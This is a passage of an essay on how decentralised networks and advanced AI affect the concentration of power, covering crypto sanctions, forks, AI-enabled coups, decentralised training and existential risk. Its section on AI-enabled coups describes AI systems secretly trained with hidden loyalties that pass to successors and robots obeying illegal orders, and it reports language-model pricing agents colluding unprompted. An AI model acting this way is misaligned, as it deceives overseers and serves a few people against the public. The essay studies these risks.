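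The sanctions on Tornado Cash had largely worked by the time they ended. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) followed the service on three blockchains until June 2025. It found that use fell sharply after the sanctions began, that the pools for large sums emptied first, and that activity did not recover when the sanctions ended. A pool hides each person only among its other users, so it becomes less useful as people leave.

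The authorities had more success against Tornado Cash's developers than against its software. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for money laundering, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Prosecutors asked in 2026 for a new trial on both, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. They say that, beyond writing code, he maintained the service and collected millions in fees, knowing that criminals used it. If they are right, Tornado Cash as a whole was less decentralised than its pools.

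A state that wants to stop a network can therefore ignore the part with no owner and pressure the companies and people around it. Some of these companies now act without a public order. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) found that the issuers of the two main dollar tokens had frozen more than $1.5 billion, and that over 94 per cent of the accounts they blocked were not on the public US sanctions list. The issuers may have made many of these freezes at the request of police or to stop thieves, but the account owners had no vote on the rules.

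Ethereum's developers have worked on two changes that would make the network harder to censor. An upgrade called Glamsterdam will write the division between validators and builders into the protocol, so that validators no longer need to trust a relay, though builders could still leave out transactions. The upgrade was on its way to a test network in October 2026, according to *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026).

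A proposal called FOCIL would deal with that. For each block, a randomly chosen committee of 16 validators would list waiting transactions, and the other validators would reject a block that left out valid ones without good reason. Even if 79 per cent of validators were censoring, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that all 16 members were. In September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation rated FOCIL a "must-ship" part of the following upgrade, Hegotá, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026). Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reported that developers had agreed to drop it by 4 December. Ethereum's main defence against a repeat is therefore not scheduled for any upgrade, more than four years after the sanctions.

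### The cryptography underneath

The developers dropped FOCIL to concentrate on a threat to the whole system. Each account on a blockchain has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign payments and votes, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Someone who could work out secret keys from public ones could spend other people's money and cast their votes. With enough validators' keys, they could also decide which blocks count. The other computers would accept these actions because the signatures would be valid.

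Bitcoin and Ethereum use elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The Ethereum Foundation wants to replace Ethereum's signatures by December 2029 and is planning for such a computer to exist as early as 2030. According to The Block, the foundation considers that date a deliberately aggressive assumption.

Many of the replacements rely on mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices that one of its AI models had found, including a much faster quantum method for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method does not break the new US standards. The group expects the attack to improve but advises everyone to keep moving to the new systems. Today's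 coins don't use lattices, so the result doesn't endanger them. It strengthens the case for signatures based on other mathematics, which Ethereum's researchers already favour for validators. It also strengthens the case for letting owners change their signature method again.

A separate set of discoveries concerns cryptography already in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, which is probably wise because publication could help thieves. For now, networks designed so that nobody has to trust a central authority must therefore trust two companies and a government to tell them how urgent the repair is.

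The repair requires central coordination. Owners will have to move their coins to new kinds of account, and some can't because they have lost their keys or died. Bitcoin's anonymous inventor is thought to have left about a million coins untouched. Users will have to either freeze coins that miss a deadline or leave them for the first person able to steal them. Any freeze would let the majority take away property that the original rules protected.

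### The right to copy and leave

Defenders of these networks reply that insiders can't abuse other members for long, because the code and the records are public. Members who object can copy both and carry on without the insiders, which is called a fork. Merchants who left Bruges after a dispute could not recreate the city elsewhere.

The takeover of the Steem blockchain in 2020 was a severe test of this reply. Steem ran a social network that paid writers in tokens, and token-holders elected the 20 main producers of its blocks. The founding company, Steemit, held about a fifth of the tokens and had said it would not vote with them. In February the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit. The elected producers feared that he would vote with its tokens, so they froze them. On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted with tokens their customers had deposited, and Sun's candidates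 replaced the producers.

Many of the most active users then copied the entire ledger and, on 20 March, launched Hive, a new network where almost everyone kept the same balance but Steemit's tokens did not exist. By the end of April Hive's tokens were worth more than Steem's. Sun had captured the network but lost much of what made it valuable, as the defenders would predict.

Both Hive and Steem's new producers used control of the software to take property. Hive left Sun's company and some of his supporters out of its token distribution, and in May the producers seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many belonging to people who had opposed Sun. Leaving Steem also depended on skilled developers who already knew one another and could rebuild the system in under three weeks. Sun's takeover had succeeded because customers had left their tokens with three exchanges for convenience.

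The editors of one wiki have had to leave their host twice. In October 2010, a few months after Shaw and Hill's data end, much of the community that wrote Wikia's *World of Warcraft* wiki copied it to a rival host and named the new site Wowpedia. Wikia kept the old site and its place in search results. In 2018 Wikia's owner bought the rival host, and in 2023 the editors copied everything and left again. The editors were free to leave, but each time they had to win back their readers.

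Copying a network works worst when the valuable part lies outside its records. When Ethereum gave up mining in 2022, some miners kept a copy of the old version running. Circle and Tether, which issue most dollar tokens, had already said they would redeem only the tokens on the new version. Billions of dollars in tokens on the miners' copy became worthless at once, and so did the loans that relied on them. Any group that left Ethereum today to escape censorship would face the same problem, because it could copy the whole ledger but would need the two issuers to agree to redeem the dollar tokens on its copy.

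## How advanced AI shifts the balance

Like a group leaving Ethereum, anyone who seizes a government depends on other people, in this case soldiers, officials and workers. When Wolfgang Kapp took Berlin in 1920, so many of them refused to help that he gave up within days. Advanced AI could do much of their work, which would make their refusal matter less.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Suppose a plot to seize power needs the help of 1,000 people, and each of them has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With 100 people it is 37 per cent, and with 20 it is 82 per cent. Real people influence one another, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a plotter who used AI to replace nine-tenths of the 1,000 could have a reasonable chance of keeping the plot secret.

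*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. The paper covers AI systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

A leader could acquire an AI workforce that is loyal only to him, even without plotting to do so from the start. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign threat buys robots in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Years later, the head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. He may not need many, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

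AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually a government would buy one and put it in charge of weapons. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because people would have to do much of the technical work, but they expected it to become easier as AI took over that work. By September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and taking part in more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). People still led most of the work, so employees might still notice something odd.

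The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computing power such a system would need. Even at the low end, one person could have a million copies working around the clock on weapons, propaganda and loopholes in the constitution, while everybody else had only weaker systems. Those copies could also help that person plant hidden loyalties in other AI systems that outside inspectors would miss.

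AI systems could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. Soldiers each decide for themselves whether to obey, while copies of one model will mostly make the same decision. If the model reliably refuses, a plotter can't find a few copies that would obey, but if it accepts the orders, nobody in the ranks will object. This check on power would then depend on how one company trained one model and who inspected it, rather than on the consciences of thousands of people.

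For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want independent groups to test whether models follow the law, and developers to share their strongest capabilities with several outside institutions. These remedies are polycentric, since they give many authorities the means to stop any one of them. But someone has to be able to compel armies and companies to adopt them, which a purely voluntary network can't do. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they think safeguards would make tempting opportunities to seize power rarer.

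This shift depends on AI that can replace soldiers as well as office workers. Armies still consist mostly of people, so leaders' need for cooperation still limits their power. Safeguards would have to be in place before that changes, because a leader who no longer needs anyone's cooperation has little reason to accept them.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies.

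If people load the ships, a dockers' strike stops all of a harbour company's trade. If machines load 90 per cent of the cargo, the same strike costs the company a tenth as much. The company might have bought the machines only to save money. A rival that kept its dockers would have higher costs, so each firm has a reason to automate even if its owners would prefer a society where workers had some bargaining power.

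Kulveit and his co-authors think that losses in one area would spread to others. Companies that earned more from automation could spend more on lobbying for laws that made further automation easier. If AI also produced most of what people read and watched, citizens might find it harder to decide for themselves whether to object.

Citizens would still have the vote, however, and could use it to tax the AI companies. Oil offers a partial test, since it also lets a government earn money without much help from its people. Many oil-rich governments have been repressive, but Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government stops depending on its people for money. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its army, courts and tax offices, and advanced AI might do those jobs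 too.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify as a concentration of power, because there might be no particular person or group to remove from power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside the people, the state and business. The term describes how the systems function and does not imply that they are persons. The paper recommends a federal, polycentric arrangement in which each of the four checks the others. One advantage is that a court or regulator could ask whether the people affected by a system can stop and replace it, without first having to identify a wrongdoer. The risk is that a company could blame an AI system for decisions the company made.

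Users' ability to leave a service is another possible check on power. Komaitis (2026) argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* that people could leave the early internet's dominant services and build others on the same open protocols, whereas today's leading AI systems are closed and make their users more dependent. He puts the chance that AI will, on balance, help democracy at "effectively zero". That seems too strong, because he also accepts that models people can download and run themselves give them more control. He calls these models exceptions to the norm, but whether they remain so depends partly on how far ahead the leading companies get.

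### When a lead feeds on itself

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, argued that two things kept large organisations from taking over in the past. The organisations wasted effort on internal quarrels and coordination, and diffusion, the spread of technology, skill and control from leaders to others, reduced their advantages. Employees changed jobs, competitors took products apart to see how they worked, and poorer countries copied richer ones.

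He thinks the advantages of scale now outweigh the effects of diffusion. Faster technological progress rewards whoever is ahead, and automation lets a small staff run a very large organisation without the usual quarrels. Companies can also let customers use a product without letting them study or change it. A buyer could once open up a machine and learn from it, but someone who uses an AI model on a company's servers sees only its answers.

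A small advantage of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose the harbour company is twice the size of its nearest rival, and larger firms grow slightly faster than smaller ones. After a year the lead has gone from 2 to 1 to 2.02 to 1, which hardly seems worth a meeting. But a bigger lead brings a bigger advantage the next year. A simple way to describe this is to let the logarithm of the lead, R, change by the same proportion each year:

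ln R(next year) = (1 + s − d) × ln R(this year)

Here s is the scale effect, the proportion by which being larger widens the lead, and d is the proportion of the lead that the rival closes by catching up. Going from 2 to 2.02 raises the logarithm by about 1.4 per cent.

| Scale effect, s | Catch-up, d | What happens to a lead of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 per cent | None | Reaches 4 to 1 in about 49 years |
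| 10 per cent | None | Reaches 4 to 1 in about 7 years |
| 10 per cent | 8 per cent | Reaches 4 to 1 in about 35 years |
| 10 per cent | 15 per cent | Falls to 1.4 to 1 in about 14 years |

The lead shrinks only if yearly catch-up exceeds the scale effect. With a scale effect of 10 per cent and no catch-up, the lead would reach about 16 to 1 in another seven years and about 256 to 1 in fourteen. Real advantages don't grow like this for ever, because markets fill up and large firms become harder to manage. But the weaker parties may not have long to act. In the coalition model, a party that grew by about a fifth went from being expelled to ruling alone.

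Buterin therefore wants to speed up diffusion, partly by having governments require it. The European Union's rule that phones must use a common charging socket is a modest example. A stronger one is the 1956 antitrust settlement that forced the American telephone monopoly AT&T to license its existing patents to others without charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that later inventions building on those patents increased by 17 per cent, mainly because of young and small companies. They found no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T's own subsidiary still supplied the network. Sharing knowledge therefore helped newcomers a good deal, but not where the leader could still shut them out of the market, as happened to Cowen and Sutter's Young Guns.

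His other remedy is unauthorised interoperability, which means making a product that works with a dominant one without its maker's permission. Cheap ink cartridges for expensive printers are a familiar example. For AI, it could mean an agent that operates a shopping site or a social network on its user's behalf, so the user can leave the company's app without losing the service. Interoperability is easier with a printer in the buyer's home than with a model on a company's server, because the company can cut off access to the server. Many countries also ban breaking the digital locks that protect a product.

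Neither remedy is purely voluntary, because a state must impose mandated diffusion and must refrain from punishing unauthorised interoperability. Faster diffusion would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

### Chips, copying and the gap between models

The leaders' advantage is easiest to see in chips and money. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. The leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves a lot outside their control. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, and the leaders' share may be much larger within a few years. In the simple model, this faster growth means the scale effect is greater than the catch-up effect.

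The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This helps small buyers only if they can get the chips. The United States restricts exports of the best ones to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Very few firms can make advanced chips, so a government that controls those firms' exports can limit who gets the chips.

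The gap between the models themselves is smaller. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of these at hacking and computer security in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A town, a union or a newspaper can run such a model on its own machines, and nobody outside can switch it off.

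A six-month lag matters more when the leaders are moving faster. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a 2026 investigation inside Anthropic by the research organisation METR. METR found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. At double speed, a six-month lag equals a year of progress at the old pace, so open models could stay six months behind and still fall further behind in ability. The leading companies also use unreleased internal models, which the comparison with public models leaves out.

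Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* identifies three main ways for developers with less computing power to keep up. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Distillation is one of the strongest forces for diffusion because followers can imitate a capability for less than the leader spent developing it. It works only while the leader sells access to its best models. If a company kept its strongest system for its own staff, as Davidson and colleagues fear, outsiders could not distil it.

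In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). He added that outside estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains. A LessWrong commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) worried that this undermines proposals to control AI by watching large data centres. Another replied that the wording does not rule out the very largest Claude models having used more.

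The disclosure is mostly good news for people who want power to stay dispersed. It means the leaders owe more of their advantage to know-how than outsiders had thought, and know-how is usually harder to keep from rivals than a data centre. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and they increasingly use it to run AI systems that do the research. A company with ten times the chips could run roughly ten times as many AI researchers. Cheap training runs therefore don't show that the scale effect is small.

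### Training a model over the internet

Volunteers might avoid depending on companies' models if they could train their own. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a company trains one model across several of its own data centres, from decentralised training, in which many independent contributors supply the computers and no central body coordinates them. Only decentralised training would make a network less dependent on a large company.

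Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to decentralised training. During ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange data after every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years. Recent projects have found ways to send much less data.

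In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps on its own, then sent the others a summary of the changes, compressed to less than 1/146 of its original size. Anyone with suitable equipment could join, so to guard against useless contributions, a program tested a sample of them to see whether each one improved the model's predictions. A blockchain rewarded useful contributors with tokens. The finished model answered 67.1 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for the similarly sized model that Meta released in 2023.

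Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used much weaker computers. They split the model into seven stages so that a contributor with a single consumer graphics card could hold one stage and pass on the results. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The system was still 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre. This is the closest anyone has come to training a sizeable language model on ordinary people's spare computers.

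The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model learns from). The figures for Agora and Covenant in the table are based on this estimate.

| Training run | Who supplied the computers | Parameters | Operations | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agora (Pluralis-8B) | 330 machines, mostly consumer | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10²² | About 3,900 times |
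| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants with data-centre chips | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10²³ | About 210 times |
| Marin 535B | One foundation's gift | 535 billion, of which 23 billion active at a time | About 2.7 × 10²⁴ | About 37 times |

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and mistakes as it goes. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the number of operations it planned to use. Marin is not a volunteer network, however. The foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Anyone can learn from the project, but it depended on one donor.

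The other two runs are also partly centralised. The Covenant run had only about 20 participants, each of whom needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Macrocosmos, a competitor, estimated in *Orion-100B* that renting that equipment cost about $50 an hour, which comes to about $36,000 a month. It concluded that almost nobody could join. The participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Agora uses a single program to admit contributors, check their software and assign them to a stage.

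No participant in Agora holds the whole model, so none can steal and sell it. Avraham and colleagues want to go further and make it impossible to extract the model from any machine, which would keep its value inside the network and give contributors a way to earn from it. But the users who left Steem could escape Justin Sun only because each of them could copy everything. Contributors who fell out with whoever controlled such a model would have to start again from nothing if they left.

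The Covenant run has already shown how fragile these groups can be. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company behind the run had left Bittensor, the blockchain it used, and those who remained were planning a trillion-parameter model. The network's ability to plan another run without the company is a point in its favour.

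Decentralised training is still far behind the leading AI models in scale. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the largest models at the time. The scale of decentralised runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and at those rates decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this growth could last and did not expect them to catch up this decade.

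Kaplan's figures make the target look a little closer. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was for a time in 2020 more powerful than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fifth of the limit that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. This comparison overstates what volunteers could do, because training an AI model needs far more communication between computers than folding proteins does. Kryś and colleagues also point out that large companies can quickly adopt any method that helps decentralised training. The volunteers publish their methods, while the companies keep many of theirs secret, so methods mostly spread from volunteers to companies.

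Some people think that catching up with frontier AI is the wrong goal. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen that draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and training at the largest scale remain concentrated, but working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not depend on matching the frontier.

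This is convincing for many purposes. A clinic that wants to summarise patients' notes without sending them to a large company may find last year's model good enough. The argument is less convincing when the aim is to resist an opponent. A contest between hackers and defenders, or between two sides' strategists, depends on how their systems compare, so a model that is excellent by last year's standards may still lose. The map is also a survey of people who build or study alternatives and are likely to be hopeful about them. Even a system that works may have few users.

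### AI that bargains for its users

AI could also help the weaker side organise. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing and rights were clear, people could settle conflicts such as pollution by private agreement, whoever held the rights at the start. Bargaining usually takes a lot of time and money, which is one reason people rely on governments and large companies. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could make bargaining cheap enough for ordinary people. An agent given its user's preferences could negotiate on their behalf with thousands of others about noise, traffic or a new building.

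If each of the 780 pairs among the forty towns needed two days of talks a year, the total would be 1,560 days. If AI agents could do most of the talking in minutes, a network without a centre might work at a much larger size than Provan and Kenis expected.

Agents could also make it easier to draw up conditional promises, which help reduce free riding. Suppose the agents write a contract in which each town agrees to pay 10 coins for the shared fleet, but only if all forty towns sign. A town that signs ends up 30 coins better off if the rest do too, and a town that refuses gets nothing because its refusal cancels the fleet, so signing is the better choice. The towns could put their coins into an account that pays the shipbuilder automatically when the fortieth town signs, so nobody would have to trust a treasurer.

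However, the company can wreck this contract by bribing one town. A contract that takes effect with 34 signatures survives six refusals, but once 34 towns have signed, each remaining town is again 9 coins better off staying out. Easier bargaining doesn't remove this trade-off, but it lets the towns quickly try many versions and find one that enough of them will accept. Software can hold a deposit but can't make a town send its sailors.

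Experiments offer some support for the optimists. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. The system read each group's opinions on a divisive question, wrote a statement that the members might share, and revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. That advantage is modest, but an AI mediator can work with thousands of groups at once. However, agreeing on a statement is much easier than paying for a fleet, and nobody in the study was trying to sabotage the talks.

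The quality of an AI agent matters when it trades real or simulated goods. In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, and the agents struck 186 deals. People with a stronger model got better terms on average, and those with a weaker one did not notice they were doing worse. Microsoft researchers who simulated a market the same year found that shopping agents tended to take the first offer they received, so a fast seller could beat a better one. Both findings are bad news for a town that bargains with a richer company, because the company could buy a better agent and the town might never know it had got worse terms.

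AI agents have also found it hard to share a resource. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups of agents would use up a simulated commons, such as a fishery, that they managed together. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of its runs. Today's models are far stronger and may do better, but greater ability doesn't give them the prospect of living beside one another for decades, as Ostrom's farmers had.

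Easier cooperation also helps those who want to collude, as Cowen warned about private protection agencies. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on a language model soon settled on prices above the competitive level in a simulated market, although nobody had told them to collude. Agents that watch every rival's prices all day would also notice a discount within minutes, leaving Caplan's price-cutters little time to profit from it.

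Easier monitoring can also both limit and aid the concentration of power. The company that buys one warehouse a year, too slowly for anyone to organise a boycott, would find it harder to go unnoticed if forty AI agents were reading the property records and sharing what they found. But a ruler could use the same tools to read his subjects' messages and find the people likely to be the first to resist.

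Much therefore depends on who controls the agents. If all forty towns used agents that ran on one company's servers, that company could learn each town's lowest acceptable offer, bias the agents' advice, or switch them off during a boycott. The towns could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but their agents would then be some months older than the one they were bargaining against.

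## Whether spreading dangerous capabilities is worse than concentrating them

An open-weight model can free a town from depending on one company's servers, but it is just as useful to a gang of extortionists, and nobody can recall it once they have downloaded it. If a tool that spread this way let a small group kill millions, spreading power might be more dangerous than concentrating it.

### A black ball in the urn

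*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one so far through luck, and they cannot put a ball back.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough to make one. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have begged his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to reveal the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some students would have worked out why, and physicists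 abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have taken years, and people would have blown up cities in the meantime.

Bostrom calls the present world order "semi-anarchic". The police can't reliably stop a small group before it acts, and no world body can make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

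Even a small risk from each group adds up when many groups have the weapon. The table assumes that each group able to use it has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others.

| Groups able to use the weapon | Chance of an attack within a year | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 100 | 10 per cent | 86 per cent |
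| 1,000 | 63 per cent | Almost certain |

How bad it is to spread dangerous capabilities depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

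Bostrom argues that the usual remedies would not be enough. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Even reducing the number of would-be attackers helps less than one might expect. Suppose a technology could need anything from one attacker to 10,000 to devastate the world, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of the four factors of ten, so the risk falls by only 7 or 8 per cent, within the 5 to 10 per cent he suggests.

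The remaining option is policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A country that refused to take part, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would endanger all the others, so some global authority would have to be able to compel it. The system would also have to be in place before the dangerous discovery, because there might be only days or hours of warning.

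Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball. He mostly leaves the drawbacks of his remedy for others to examine, though he acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure.

### The danger of a single authority

Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann focus on that failure in their reply, written for the Foresight Institute, a Californian technology non-profit. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of their book, argues that a single authority strong enough to stop every attacker would be the greatest prize in history. The greater the power on offer, the harder people compete for it and the less likely it is that all the competitors mean well. Even if good people won, others could threaten or blackmail them. States that feared such an authority might also attack before it was complete,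 so trying to create it could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

Hanson, the economist who proposed private law under antitrust rules, made a related argument in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. If a person's mood changed every month and any suicidal month were fatal, living 83 years would take about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government would need a far longer run, because one spell of madness or bad judgement at the top could end civilisation. When one of many independent powers destroys itself, others take over its place and resources.

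By the same arithmetic as in the table, a single authority with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ruining everything has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years, the same risk that a thousand such groups create in one year. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest over very long periods, unless the authority is much more dangerous than any single group. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann give reasons to think it would be. But one of Hanson's readers noted that governments can require a change of mood to last several years before it takes control.

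Replacing a failed power also works only if the damage stays inside its borders. Covid-19 spread from one city to nearly every country, and the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in its first two years. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of humanity, far below the 15 per cent that Bostrom counts as devastation, but a deadlier germ could spread just as widely. Having many governments would protect people from it only if some of them could keep it out.

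A world government might also be impossible to remove. A post on Econlib (2005) argued that totalitarian states have been short-lived partly because competing with free rivals forced them to expose their future leaders to outside ideas, which weakened those leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that nobody could leave, which would remove the main safeguard in most schemes for voluntary order.

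People trusted to guard against dangerous capabilities can also use them to attack. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory had sent them, although some experts doubt the evidence. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest programme to make them. An anthrax leak from one of its military plants killed at least 66 people in 1979. By Bostrom's own estimate, a worldwide police force with a million officers would include at least one person who wanted to end civilisation.

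Hanson also questioned whether the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing small groups becoming deadlier over time. This is a good answer to people who think the trend is already visible, but it is less effective against Bostrom, because a black ball could arrive without a trend, just as the idea of the chain reaction came to Szilard during a walk.

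### Defences that anyone can use

Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, wants to avoid both dangers by changing which technologies arrive first. Bostrom had already recommended slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin added that the protective ones should not depend on a central authority. He called the approach "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration.

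Vitalik Buterin's model is Switzerland, whose mountains protected its small cantons. Good locks, vaccines and encryption might protect people in a similar way. In *d/acc* (2025) he warned that spreading technology without regard to defence leaves people exposed to catastrophe, or to somebody who offers protection and then rules them permanently. That warning weakens the case for his later wish that governments force leading companies to share technology, unless they start with defensive technology.

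In computer security, one defence he recommends is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. The best-known example is seL4, a freely available operating system core that keeps programs apart, so a hacker who takes over one can't reach the rest. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann report in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that it withstood an attack by professional hackers whom no other software had resisted. The proof still assumes that the hardware works as designed. Adoption has been a bigger problem, because most of the world's software runs on older, less secure foundations that companies can't afford to replace at once. Peterson and colleagues suggest upgrading gradually, as cities do when they prepare for earthquakes by having owners strengthen old buildings during renovations. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer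 than 10,000 lines of code, but AI that can write such proofs should make future ones much less work.

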